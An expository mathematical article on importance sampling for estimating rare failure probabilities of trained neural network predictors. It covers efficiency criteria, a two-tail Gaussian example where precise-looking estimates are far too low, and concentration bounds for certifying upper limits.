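# Certifiable importance sampling for rare failures of neural network predictors

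## What is estimated, and how does importance sampling estimate it?

Importance sampling is a simulation method for estimating an average that depends mostly on rare cases. The tester draws from a distribution that produces those cases more often and multiplies each result by a weight that corrects for the change in distribution. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, lists insurance company failures and electrical blackouts among the rare events that call for it. *Designing Importance Samplers to Simulate Machine Learning Predictors via Optimization* (Huang, Lam and Zhao, 2018) applies the method to trained machine learning models, where the rare event is an output above a high threshold.

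The setting takes little notation. A predictor $g$ maps an input $x$, a list of numbers, to a single number. Training is over, so $g$ does not change. Inputs arrive at random from a known input distribution with density $p$, and the predictor fails on every input with $g(x) \ge \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a threshold. Those inputs make up the failure region. The target is the failure probability

$$\mu = P(g(X) \ge \gamma), \qquad X \sim p.$$

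An image classifier computes a score for each category and predicts the category with the highest score. Suppose we add Gaussian noise to every pixel of an image it classifies correctly, and want the probability that the prediction changes. This fits the form above if $g(x)$ is the highest score among the wrong categories minus the score of the right one, and $\gamma = 0$. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives this probability as a statistical measure of robustness. A search for adversarial examples instead looks for any nearby image that fools the classifier, and such an image may exist even if random noise almost never produces it. *SCARCE* (2026) reports a test of this kind on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a million random perturbations per image to determine the true probability.

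The other standard case is a crash in a simulated driving scenario, where $x$ holds everything random in the scenario. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, write $x$ as a trace with one random entry per time step, and the simulator turns the trace into a failure or a safe run. Somebody has to build a model of the input distribution, and every estimated probability is relative to that model. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* mentions building it from expert knowledge or learning it from real-world data. Unlike a predictor $g$, a simulator also has no formula one can analyse. To get around this, Bai and colleagues label past or simulated runs as crash or no crash, train a neural network on the labels, and treat all inputs where the network's output reaches, say, 0.5 as the failure region. The resulting $\mu$ is the probability of the learned region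 and only approximates the probability of a real crash.

### What plain Monte Carlo costs

The obvious estimate is to draw $n$ inputs from $p$, run the predictor on each, and report the fraction that fail. Each run yields 1 with probability $\mu$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $\mu(1-\mu)$ and the fraction has standard deviation $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/n}$. An error of 0.001 hardly matters if $\mu$ is 0.3 and makes the estimate worthless if $\mu$ is one in a million, so the useful quantity is the relative error, the standard deviation divided by the true value:

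$$\frac{1}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{n\mu}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\mu}}.$$

For a relative error of 10% this gives $n \approx 100/\mu$, so the tester has to see about a hundred failures. At $\mu = 10^{-9}$, Owen calculates, that takes $10^{11}$ runs. *SCARCE* uses a million perturbations per image, which is enough for 10% relative error only when $\mu$ is at least $10^{-4}$. For an image with $\mu = 10^{-7}$, a million perturbations would produce no failures about nine times in ten. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, put the accident rate of human drivers on the order of 1.5 per $10^8$ miles. If one run simulates one mile, estimating that rate with 10% relative error takes nearly seven billion runs.

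A tester who wants a guarantee will ask for a stated accuracy with a stated confidence: the estimate $\hat\mu_n$ should miss $\mu$ by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. Chebyshev's inequality turns the variance of a single run's output $Z$ into a sufficient number of runs,

$$n \ge \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2\mu^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 10\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, that is 2,000 times the squared relative error of one run, or about $2000/\mu$ for plain sampling. The inequality is loose, but the number of runs plain sampling needs does grow as $1/\mu$. Arief and colleagues prove that if $\mu$ shrinks exponentially while $n$ grows only polynomially, the probability that the relative error exceeds any fixed fraction below 100% tends to one. When $n\mu$ is close to zero, almost every batch contains no failure, so the estimate is 0 and the relative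 error is 100%. In the rare batch with a failure, the estimate is at least $1/n$, which is far above $\mu$.

### Drawing from another distribution

The tester draws inputs from a proposal, a distribution with density $q$ that the tester chooses. Each sampled input $x$ has a weight equal to the likelihood ratio $L(x) = p(x)/q(x)$, which is below 1 where $q$ produces $x$ more often than $p$ would and above 1 where $q$ produces it less often. The weighted output $Z$ of one run is $L(x)$ if the predictor fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise. The estimate of $\mu$ is the average of $Z$ over $n$ independent runs.

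This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly $\mu$. Write $F$ for the failure region. Then

$$E_q[Z] = \int_{F \cap \{q>0\}} \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, q(x)\,dx = \int_{F \cap \{q>0\}} p(x)\,dx$$

$$= \int_F p(x)\,dx = \mu.$$

The second line holds only if $q$ is positive wherever $p$ is positive and the predictor fails. If $q$ is zero on part of the failure region, the mean of $Z$ is $\mu$ minus the probability of that part under $p$, and more runs do not remove this bias. On safe inputs, $q$ may be zero. Even when the estimator is unbiased, the estimate from the tester's one batch can be far from $\mu$, because unbiasedness only concerns the average over all possible batches.

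Computing the weights requires both densities in full, which is one reason to require a known input distribution. If $p$ is known only up to a constant factor, a tester can divide the weighted sum by the sum of the weights, a variant called self-normalised importance sampling. The lecture-note chapter *Importance sampling* points out that the result is slightly biased. Unlike the ordinary version, this variant also has a lower bound on its relative variance (the square of the relative error) for a rare event. Owen's bound gives about $4/n$ for $n$ runs, so 10% accuracy takes some 400 runs however good the proposal is.

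What separates a good proposal from a bad one is the second moment of $Z$. Dividing it by $\mu^2$ gives the relative second moment, which equals one plus the relative variance of a single run, and a line of algebra puts it in a form that is easy to read:

$$\frac{E_q[Z^2]}{\mu^2} = \frac{1}{\mu^2}\int_F \frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}\,dx = \frac{E_p[\,L(X) \mid X \in F\,]}{\mu}.$$

The right-hand side is the average weight of a failing input, with failures weighted by their probability under $p$, divided by $\mu$. Plain sampling gives every input weight 1, so the right-hand side is $1/\mu$. A good proposal reduces the weights of the likely failures to about $\mu$.

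The formula also gives an ideal proposal $q^*$, which is $p$ restricted to the failure region $F$ and rescaled to integrate to one, so $q^*(x) = p(x)/\mu$ on $F$ and 0 elsewhere. Every draw from $q^*$ fails and has weight exactly $\mu$, so the variance is zero and a single run returns the answer. Owen calls it "perfect, but unattainable". Computing the weights requires $\mu$, the quantity being estimated. Sampling from $q^*$ is possible in principle, by drawing from $p$ and keeping only the failures, but each kept draw takes about $1/\mu$ runs and its weight is still unknown. The ideal proposal is still a useful target, and the lecture notes *Importance sampling II* recommend a $q$ as nearly proportional to $p$ on the failure region as possible.

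### One tail of a Gaussian

For a single standard normal input $X$ with failure when $X \ge 4$, the failure probability can be computed exactly and is about $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$. Plain sampling needs about 3.2 million runs for a relative error of 10%. A batch of 100,000 plain runs contains about three failures on average, and about one batch in 24 contains none.

Take the normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1, written $N(4,1)$, as the proposal. Half of its draws now fail. The weight is

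$$L(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4)^2/2}} = e^{8-4x},$$

which is largest at the edge of the failure region, where it equals $e^{-8} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-4}$, and falls quickly beyond it. So no run can contribute more than about ten times $\mu$. Completing the square in $p^2/q$ gives the second moment in closed form,

$$E_q[Z^2] = \int_4^\infty \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{16-(x+4)^2/2}\,dx = e^{16}\,P(X \ge 8) \approx 5.5 \times 10^{-9}.$$

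Dividing this second moment by $\mu^2 \approx 1.0 \times 10^{-9}$ gives a relative second moment of about 5.5 and a relative variance of about 4.5, so 450 runs reduce the relative error to 10%. Plain sampling would need 7,000 times as many runs.

Half the draws from $N(4,1)$ land on safe inputs. The chapter *Importance sampling* instead uses an exponential distribution with rate 1 that starts at 4, so every draw fails. Its relative second moment is about 2.5, so a relative error of 10% takes about 150 runs. With rate 4, which Owen sets as an exercise, the density falls off almost as fast as the Gaussian tail beyond 4, and the relative second moment drops to 1.01. A single run then has a relative error of about 10%. This $q$ is close to $q^*$, but it is available only because the failure region is one interval whose edge the tester knows.

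### Criteria for an efficient proposal

A single number such as 5.5 describes one predictor at one threshold. To state theorems, researchers embed the problem in a family indexed by a rarity parameter, which makes the failure less likely as it moves in one direction. For failures of the form $g(x) \ge \gamma$, the threshold can be this parameter, since $\mu$ goes to zero as $\gamma$ increases. In the image example, where the threshold stays at 0, one could shrink the noise instead. The theorems then describe how fast the sampling effort needed for a given relative accuracy grows as the failure becomes rarer. The following figures are for the Gaussian tail, with $N(\gamma,1)$ as the proposal at each threshold.

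| Threshold $\gamma$ | Failure probability $\mu$ | Plain runs for 10% relative error | Relative second moment with $N(\gamma,1)$ | Weighted runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.3 \times 10^{-2}$ | 4,300 | 3.3 | 230 |
| 4 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 3.2 million | 5.5 | 450 |
| 6 | $9.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{11}$ | 7.9 | 690 |
| 8 | $6.2 \times 10^{-16}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ | 10.3 | 930 |

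The strictest of the common criteria is bounded relative error: the relative second moment stays below some fixed constant however rare the failure becomes, so one fixed number of runs will do for the whole family. The proposal $N(\gamma,1)$ does not have this property, because its relative second moment grows roughly like $1.25\,\gamma$. It has a slightly weaker one, asymptotic optimality, also called logarithmic efficiency. The relative second moment may grow, but at most polynomially while the failure becomes exponentially rarer. The textbook form of the condition is a limit,

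$$\lim_{\gamma\to\infty} \frac{\log E_q[Z^2]}{\log \mu} = 2.$$

Plain sampling has the value 1 here, since its second moment is $\mu$ itself. The best possible value is 2, because $E_q[Z^2]$ cannot be smaller than $\mu^2$. *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, by L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, gives a general way to construct estimators that pass this test but fail the stricter one, by letting the variance be $\mu^2$ times a polynomial in the rarity parameter. The proposal $N(\gamma,1)$ for the Gaussian tail is an example. The exponential proposal with rate $\gamma$ does better than both criteria require, since its relative error tends to zero.

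Bai and colleagues treat the limit and polynomial growth as equivalent, but the limit is slightly weaker. It only requires the relative second moment to grow more slowly than every power of $1/\mu$, so the moment can still grow faster than any polynomial in $\gamma$. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, describe the usual aim of the literature as sub-exponential growth of the relative variance. The difference matters little in the Gaussian example, but a tester needs the polynomial version to work out how many runs to do.

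Arief and colleagues use that version to define an efficiency certificate, which guarantees that the estimate lands within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a number of runs polynomial in $\log(1/\mu)$. By the Chebyshev bound, a relative second moment polynomial in $\log(1/\mu)$ is enough. In the Gaussian example $\log(1/\mu)$ is about $\gamma^2/2$, so $N(\gamma,1)$ easily meets this condition. Arief and colleagues use "relative error" for the variance divided by $\mu^2$, which is the square of the quantity defined above, so bounds from their paper need a square root before they can be compared with those from Bai and colleagues.

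These criteria all describe only how the number of runs grows, so a polynomial with a huge constant satisfies them. L'Ecuyer and colleagues stress that the standard definitions also ignore computing time, which for a neural network includes the time needed to find a suitable $q$.

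## How can an unbiased estimate look precise and be far too low?

Every criterion for a good proposal depends on the true second moment $E_q[Z^2]$, which testers usually cannot compute, so they estimate it from the same runs that produce the failure estimate. They divide the sample variance of the weighted outputs by the number of runs and report the square root as the standard error. A small standard error usually accompanies an accurate estimate, but with a poor proposal the estimate can be too low by any factor even when the standard error is small. This can happen even when the failure region is just the two tails of a normal distribution.

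### One missed tail

Let $X$ be standard normal, and let the predictor fail when $X \ge 4$ or $X \le -3.6$. The right tail has probability $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$ and the left tail $1.59 \times 10^{-4}$, so $\mu$ is about $1.91 \times 10^{-4}$, and five sixths of it lies on the left. Suppose the tester has found failures only on the right and draws from $N(4,1)$, which worked well for that tail alone. Even a careful tester could miss the left tail. Arief and colleagues point to the cross-entropy method, a popular black-box technique that repeatedly refits a proposal from a chosen family to the most extreme inputs drawn so far. If the family is too simple, the fitted proposal may cover one group of failures and leave out another.

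The density of $N(4,1)$ is positive everywhere, so the estimate is unbiased. In 10,000 runs, about half fail, all on the right, with weights of at most $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$. The estimate is about $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$, with a standard error of about $6.7 \times 10^{-7}$, or 2%. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly $3.0 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3.3 \times 10^{-5}$. The true value is six times the estimate and more than 230 standard errors above it.

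A draw from $N(4,1)$ reaches the left tail only if it falls 7.6 standard deviations below its mean, which has probability $1.5 \times 10^{-14}$. The chance of even one such draw in 10,000 runs is $1.5 \times 10^{-10}$. If it did happen, the weight would be at least

$$L(-3.6) = e^{8 + 4 \times 3.6} = e^{22.4} \approx 5.3 \times 10^9,$$

and on average, over all draws that land in the left tail, it would be about $1.07 \times 10^{10}$. Multiplying this average by the probability of a hit gives $1.59 \times 10^{-4}$, exactly the probability of the left tail. So the mean of $Z$ is right, but five sixths of it comes from runs that almost never occur.

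If seven billion testers each did 10,000 runs, about one of them would draw a sample from the left tail and report an estimated probability of at least half a million. The others would report something close to $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$. The average over all of them would be around $1.91 \times 10^{-4}$, as unbiasedness requires, but no single tester would report anything near it.

The true second moment includes the rare hits on the left. Completing the square, as for the single tail, gives a left-tail contribution of $e^{16}P(X \le 0.4) \approx 5.8 \times 10^6$, and dividing by $\mu^2$ gives a relative second moment of $1.6 \times 10^{14}$. For plain sampling it is about 5,200. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ weighted runs, compared with 520,000 plain ones. A million plain runs would contain about 190 failures, about 160 of them on the left.

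### The under-estimation theorem

Arief and colleagues prove that the example above is typical of a family of problems in which the predictor fails when $X \ge \gamma$ or $X \le -k\gamma$, with $k$ between 0 and 3, and the proposal is $N(\gamma,1)$. The example has $\gamma = 4$ and $k = 0.9$.

The first part of the theorem concerns the true relative second moment, which grows exponentially in $\gamma$. The reason is visible in the closed form

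$$E_q[Z^2] = e^{\gamma^2}\left[P(X \ge 2\gamma) + P(X \le (1-k)\gamma)\right].$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the right tail and is harmless, while the second comes from the missed tail. When $k$ is below 1, the second term tends to 1 as $\gamma$ grows, so the second moment grows like $e^{\gamma^2}$ while $\mu^2$ shrinks. When $k$ is between 1 and 3, the second term shrinks roughly like $e^{-(k-1)^2\gamma^2/2}$, which is too slow to bring the second moment down to the order of $\mu^2$. The two rates balance at $k = 3$, which explains the upper limit in the theorem.

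The second part describes what the tester observes when the number of runs $n$ is polynomial in $\gamma$. Except with a probability of order $\gamma/(n\varepsilon^2)$, the estimate lies within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $P(X \ge \gamma)$, the probability of the right tail alone. With the same exception, the relative second moment computed from the sample stays below

$$\frac{1+\varepsilon}{(1-\varepsilon)^2}\cdot\frac{e^{\gamma^2}P(X \ge 2\gamma)}{P(X \ge \gamma)^2},$$

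where the second fraction is the relative second moment of the one-tail problem, which grows only linearly in $\gamma$. The argument is short. A batch contains a left-tail hit with probability at most $n\,P(X \ge (1+k)\gamma)$, which is exponentially small. Every other batch looks like a batch from the one-tail problem, where Chebyshev's inequality applies with a small variance.

For $k = 0.9$ the numbers are as follows.

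| $\gamma$ | True $\mu$ | Estimate settles near | Too low by a factor of | Relative second moment in a typical sample | True relative second moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 6 | 5.5 | $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 6 | $3.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | $9.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | 35 | 7.9 | $2.7 \times 10^{30}$ |
| 8 | $3.0 \times 10^{-13}$ | $6.2 \times 10^{-16}$ | 485 | 10.3 | $5.4 \times 10^{52}$ |

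*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier conference version, gives a looser bound on the sample's relative second moment, of order $n^2$ with probability above $1 - 2^{-n}$. Simple algebra gives a tighter bound of $n$, because for any $n$ non-negative numbers that are not all zero, the mean of the squares is at most $n$ times the square of the mean. So 10,000 runs cannot yield a relative second moment above 10,000, however large the true one is. The ratio is undefined only when no run fails, which has probability below $2^{-n}$ because more than half the draws from $N(\gamma,1)$ fail.

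The size of the under-estimate depends on $k$. At $k = 1$ the two tails are equally likely, and the estimate settles at half the true value. When $k > 1$, the missed tail is the less likely one and its share of $\mu$ vanishes as $\gamma$ grows, so the estimate settles close to the true value even though the variance still explodes. In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) conclude that variance is too strict a criterion in such cases.

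### The counterexamples of Glasserman and Wang

The difficulty with variance was known long before anyone applied importance sampling to neural networks. Large deviations theory, which studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink, also identifies the most likely way for such an event to happen. A standard approach was to shift the input distribution to make this way typical, which gives an asymptotically optimal estimator in many problems. *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) gives examples, including random walks, in which this approach provably performs badly. As the event becomes rarer, the variance in some examples decreases more slowly than that of plain sampling, while in others it increases or is infinite. In all the examples, the rare event can occur in more than one way.

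A random walk with normal steps, which Choi and Glynn also use, connects these results to the two-tail problem. The walk adds $m$ independent standard normal steps, and it fails if the average step is at least $a$ or at most $-b$, with $b$ larger than $a$. The most likely failure is an average of exactly $a$, so the recipe gives every step mean $a$. The sum divided by $\sqrt{m}$ is a standard normal variable, so this is the two-tail problem with $\gamma = a\sqrt{m}$ and $k = b/a$.

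The closed form for the second moment shows how the recipe falls short for different values of $k$. For $k$ between 1 and about 2.41 ($1+\sqrt{2}$), the variance increases as the event becomes rarer. Choi and Glynn work out the case $k = 2$, where the second moment grows like $e^{a^2m/2}$. For $k$ between 2.41 and about 2.73 ($1+\sqrt{3}$), the variance falls, but more slowly than that of plain sampling. For $k$ between 2.73 and 3, the recipe has lower variance than plain sampling but is not asymptotically optimal.

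The variance here can be infinite if the input distribution is lopsided, though never if it is normal. Suppose the input density falls off like $e^{-3x}$ on the right and like $e^{x}$ on the left, and the tester multiplies it by $e^{2x}$ to favour the right. The weights are then proportional to $e^{-2x}$. The left tail contributes to the second moment in proportion to the integral of $e^{x}e^{-2x} = e^{-x}$ over large negative $x$, which diverges.

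In the two-tail example, the recipe would have made a better choice than the tester did. The most likely failure there is $-3.6$, so the recipe would have chosen $N(-3.6,1)$. That proposal would have missed the right tail, leaving the estimate about 17% too low instead of at a sixth of the true value. Its relative second moment would still have been about $4 \times 10^{12}$. To fix the problem, Glasserman and Wang gave explicit weight to the less likely paths that the recipe neglects, and Chan and Lai (2007) took up the same problem a decade later in *Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities*. In the two-tail example, an even mixture of $N(4,1)$ and $N(-3.6,1)$ covers both tails.

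### Why diagnostics on the sample do not help

Suppose two testers use the same 10,000 draws from $N(4,1)$, one for the two-tail problem and the other for the one-tail problem, where only $X \ge 4$ is a failure. Their records contain the same inputs, weights and failures unless at least one draw lands below $-3.6$, which has probability $1.5 \times 10^{-10}$. When the records match, any diagnostic computed from them has the same value for both testers. The second tester's estimate is correct to about 2%, so a check that rejected the first tester's estimate would almost always reject this accurate one too.

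Testers often use the sample variance as a stopping rule, sampling until the estimated relative error falls below some tolerance. In the two-tail example, a tolerance of 10% ends the simulation after about 450 runs. Choi and Glynn explain that, in general, the inputs that contribute most to the mean of $Z$ need not be the ones that contribute most to its second moment. A sample can therefore contain plenty of the first and none of the second, which makes the estimated error temporarily small. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, likewise call the empirical variance inherently unreliable as a test of convergence.

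The effective sample size is meant to show how many equally weighted draws the weighted sample is worth. For weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ it is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ESS}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which runs from 1, when one draw has all the weight, to $n$, when all weights are equal. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes it as an approximation to a more reasonable quantity that nobody can compute in practice. Applied to the weighted outputs, it is about 1,800 out of 10,000 in the two-tail example, which looks healthy. Applied to the weights of all the draws, safe ones included, it is only around ten, because a few draws near 0 have weights in the hundreds or more. That would worry any tester, but the figure is equally low in the one-tail problem, where the estimate is fine. It measures how well $q$ covers the bulk of $p$, and the bulk is safe.

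Other checks examine only the largest weights. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) aims for a diagnostic that uses only the observed weights, and replaces the raw weights with more stable ones. In the two-tail example, the weights of the failing runs cluster below an upper bound of $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$, so none stands out as extreme.

Repeating the experiment with fresh random numbers does not reveal the error. Twenty batches of 10,000 runs will agree to within a few per cent, and the chance that any of them contains a left-tail hit is about three in a billion. Their agreement shows only that the estimator is stable around $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$. A longer simulation is more misleading, because at a million runs the standard error falls to 0.2% while the estimate is still six times too low.

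These diagnostics do catch some bad proposals. If we draw 100 inputs from $N(8,1)$ in the one-tail problem, nearly all of them fail, but they lie far beyond the edge at 4, and most of the failure probability is near that edge. The estimate is usually more than ten times too low. The draw closest to the edge has most of the total weight, so the effective sample size is usually below 2, which is a clear warning. Choi and Glynn contrast this error with shifting the proposal too little, which is easier to notice because a small batch then contains no failures and the estimate is zero.

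Their main theorem says that when the number of runs is too small, the estimate converges to the probability of a smaller event, the part of the failure region that this many runs can reach. They also plot accuracy against the number of runs for the normal walk with $a = 1$ and $b = 1.2$. Accuracy first improves, then stays flat while the unvisited left side is the main source of error, and improves again only when the simulation is large enough to produce failures there. The standard error shrinks as usual even on the flat stretch. Plain sampling starts to reach the left side with fewer runs, so beyond a certain number of runs it is the better method.

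Chatterjee and Diaconis show how many runs are needed in terms of $q^*$, the input distribution restricted to the failure region. Let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(q^*(x)/q(x))$ over inputs drawn from $q^*$. If the logarithm varies little between failures, about $e^D$ runs are both necessary and sufficient for good relative accuracy. In the two-tail example the logarithm differs enormously between the tails, and more than $e^D$ runs are needed. A tester needs about $7 \times 10^{13}$ runs to expect a single hit in the left tail. Both calculations require knowing where the failures are, including those that no run has reached.

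## When does an unbiased estimate give a valid upper bound?

To certify that a predictor rarely fails, a tester needs an upper bound on its failure probability $\mu$. A valid upper bound at confidence $1-\delta$ is a number $U$, computed from the simulated runs, such that $\mu \le U$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random draws. This guarantee must hold for every failure region the tester's assumptions allow, including one with a tail that no run has reached. Unbiasedness alone guarantees only a lower bound at this confidence.

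### The lower bound needs no control of the weights

Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random quantity reaches $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$. Weighted outputs are never negative, so the inequality applies to their average $m$:

$$P\!\left(m \ge \frac{\mu}{\delta}\right) \le \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu \ge \delta\, m \ \text{ with confidence } 1-\delta.$$

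The tester can use this lower bound without knowing anything about the weights or the variance. In the two-tail example the estimate was $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$, so with $\delta = 5\%$ the bound is $\mu \ge 1.6 \times 10^{-6}$, which is true. The bound still holds if $q$ is zero on part of the failure region, because the mean of $Z$ is then below $\mu$.

Splitting the runs into $k$ independent batches recovers most of the lost factor of 20. The chance that all $k$ batch estimates reach $\mu/a$ is at most $a^k$. Setting $a = \delta^{1/k}$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\mu$ is at least $\delta^{1/k}$ times the smallest batch estimate. With ten batches of 1,000 runs the factor is 0.74, and the smallest of the ten estimates is usually about 10% below their average, so the bound rises to about $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$. Because this is a lower bound on $\mu$, a tester can use it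 to reject a predictor as too dangerous but never to approve one.

No similar argument gives an upper bound. A non-negative average cannot often be far above its mean, because that would raise the mean, but it can almost always be far below its mean if a few enormous values make up the difference. In the two-tail example, all but about one of the seven billion testers get an estimate that is six times too low. An upper bound based on the estimate fails when the estimate is far too low, so the tester needs some reason to believe that this is unlikely.

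### A known maximum weight

Suppose the tester knows a number $B$ such that $L(x) \le B$ for every failing input $x$. Safe inputs may have any weight. On the failure region $F$ we then have $q(x) \ge p(x)/B$, and integrating over $F$ shows that a run from $q$ fails with probability at least $\mu/B$. So

$$P(\text{no failure in } n \text{ runs}) \le \left(1 - \frac{\mu}{B}\right)^n \le e^{-n\mu/B}.$$

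If $\mu$ were larger than $B\ln(1/\delta)/n$, this probability would be below $\delta$. A tester who sees no failure in $n$ runs can therefore report

$$\mu \le \frac{B\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

with confidence $1-\delta$. Plain sampling is the case $B = 1$. With $\delta = 5\%$ and 10,000 runs without a failure, plain sampling gives $\mu \le 3.0 \times 10^{-4}$, and a proposal with $B = 0.003$ gives $\mu \le 9.0 \times 10^{-7}$.

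The tester does not need to know exactly which inputs fail, only a bound on the weight over some set that contains them all. Suppose $X$ is standard normal and the tester can prove only that every failure has $x \ge 4$. If the tester samples from $N(4,1)$, the weight on that half-line is at most $e^{-8} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-4}$. If 10,000 runs produce no failure, then $\mu \le 1.0 \times 10^{-7}$. Without any runs, the proof would give only $\mu \le P(X \ge 4) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{-5}$.

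When some runs fail, the tester can count them, compute an upper limit on the chance that a run fails, and multiply it by $B$. This bound is valid but loose, because it treats every failure as if it had the largest possible weight. In the one-tail problem, about half of 10,000 runs fail and the bound is $1.7 \times 10^{-4}$, more than five times the true value. A tighter bound has to use the actual weights.

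### A known second moment

Maurer (2003), in *A Bound on the Deviation Probability for Sums of Non-Negative Random Variables*, proved an inequality that suits weighted outputs well. For the average $m$ of $n$ independent runs, it is

$$P(m \le \mu - t) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{n t^2}{2\,E_q[Z^2]}\right).$$

The proof starts from the fact that $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$ for every $x \ge 0$. Putting $x = \beta Z$ for some positive $\beta$, taking means and using $1 + y \le e^y$ gives

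$$E_q[e^{-\beta Z}] \le \exp\!\left(-\beta\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2 E_q[Z^2]\right).$$

Since the runs are independent, the mean of $e^{-\beta n m}$ is at most the $n$-th power of the right-hand side. The quantity $e^{-\beta n m}$ is large exactly when the estimate is low, so Markov's inequality, applied to it instead of to $m$, now limits the chance of a low estimate:

$$P(m \le \mu - t) \le \exp\!\left(-n\beta t + \tfrac{1}{2}n\beta^2 E_q[Z^2]\right).$$

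The choice $\beta = t/E_q[Z^2]$ makes the right-hand side smallest and yields the theorem.

The first step fails for negative $x$, so the argument requires $Z$ to be non-negative, but $Z$ needs no upper limit. Rare, enormous weights affect the bound only through their full contribution to the second moment. In the two-tail example, $E_q[Z^2]$ is about $5.8 \times 10^6$. With that value and 10,000 runs, the theorem allows the estimate to be six times too low with probability essentially 1, and this is what happens.

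A tester rarely knows $E_q[Z^2]$ exactly, but a weight bound supplies an upper limit. If $Z \le B$, then $Z^2 \le BZ$, and taking means gives $E_q[Z^2] \le B\mu$. Maurer lists this version as a corollary. The unknown $\mu$ now appears on both sides, so one more step is necessary. Setting the probability equal to $\delta$ gives $t = \sqrt{c\mu}$ with

$$c = \frac{2B\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, $\mu - \sqrt{c\mu} < m$. This is a quadratic inequality in $\sqrt{\mu}$, and its solution is

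$$\mu \le U = \left(\frac{\sqrt{c} + \sqrt{c + 4m}}{2}\right)^2.$$

With no failures, $m = 0$ and $U = c$, which is twice the bound from the direct argument. When $m$ is much larger than $c$, $U$ is approximately $m + \sqrt{cm}$, so its relative excess over the estimate is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\cdot\frac{B}{m}}.$$

The ratio of $B$ to the failure probability is therefore what matters. For the one-tail problem with $N(\gamma,1)$, it grows only like $2.5\,\gamma$. At $\gamma = 4$ it is 10.6, and about 7,000 runs bring $U$ within 10% of the estimate at 95% confidence. For a neural network, the corresponding $B$ comes from locating the most likely failure inputs and proving that the half-spaces they define cover all other failure inputs.

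Maurer also extends his inequality to sequences in which each variable may depend on the earlier ones, so a tester may adjust the proposal $q$ after each run, provided the limit on the second moment holds for every proposal used. *Some Bounds on the Deviation Probability for Sums of Nonnegative Random Variables* (From, 2010) derives several further bounds of the same type and compares them with Maurer's.

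### Other concentration inequalities for weighted runs

An inequality that limits how far an average strays from its mean, at a finite number of runs, is called a concentration inequality. The best-known ones assume outputs between 0 and 1. Dividing every weighted output by $B$ puts it in that range, and multiplying the result by $B$ afterwards restores the scale. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, set out three of them as upper limits on the mean. After rescaling, Hoeffding's inequality is

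$$\mu \le m + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Its margin is the same whether the failures are common or rare, which makes it a poor choice when $\mu$ is much smaller than $B$. Bennett's inequality, here in a simplified form close to Bernstein's, replaces most of the margin with a term that depends on the variance:

$$\mu \le m + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{B\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

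When only low estimates matter, Bernstein's inequality can do without $B$ in the last term, but it still requires the true variance. The empirical Bernstein inequality puts the sample variance $V_n$ in its place:

$$\mu \le m + \sqrt{\frac{2V_n\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7B\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

Maurer and Pontil first prove that, with confidence $1-\delta/2$, the true standard deviation exceeds the sample one by at most $B\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/(n-1)}$. They then substitute this bound into Bennett's inequality, applied with the remaining failure probability $\delta/2$. The substitution adds $2B\ln(2/\delta)/(n-1)$ to the last term, which accounts for the 7/3. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), replacing the true variance with its estimate loosens the bound relatively little.

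A fourth inequality, also due to Hoeffding, uses the relative entropy between two coin flips,

$$\mathrm{kl}(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The kl upper bound is the largest $u$ for which $n\,\mathrm{kl}(m/B,\,u/B) \le \ln(1/\delta)$. With no failures, it is almost exactly the bound from the direct argument. It is always at least as tight as the bound from $E_q[Z^2] \le B\mu$, but it has no closed form.

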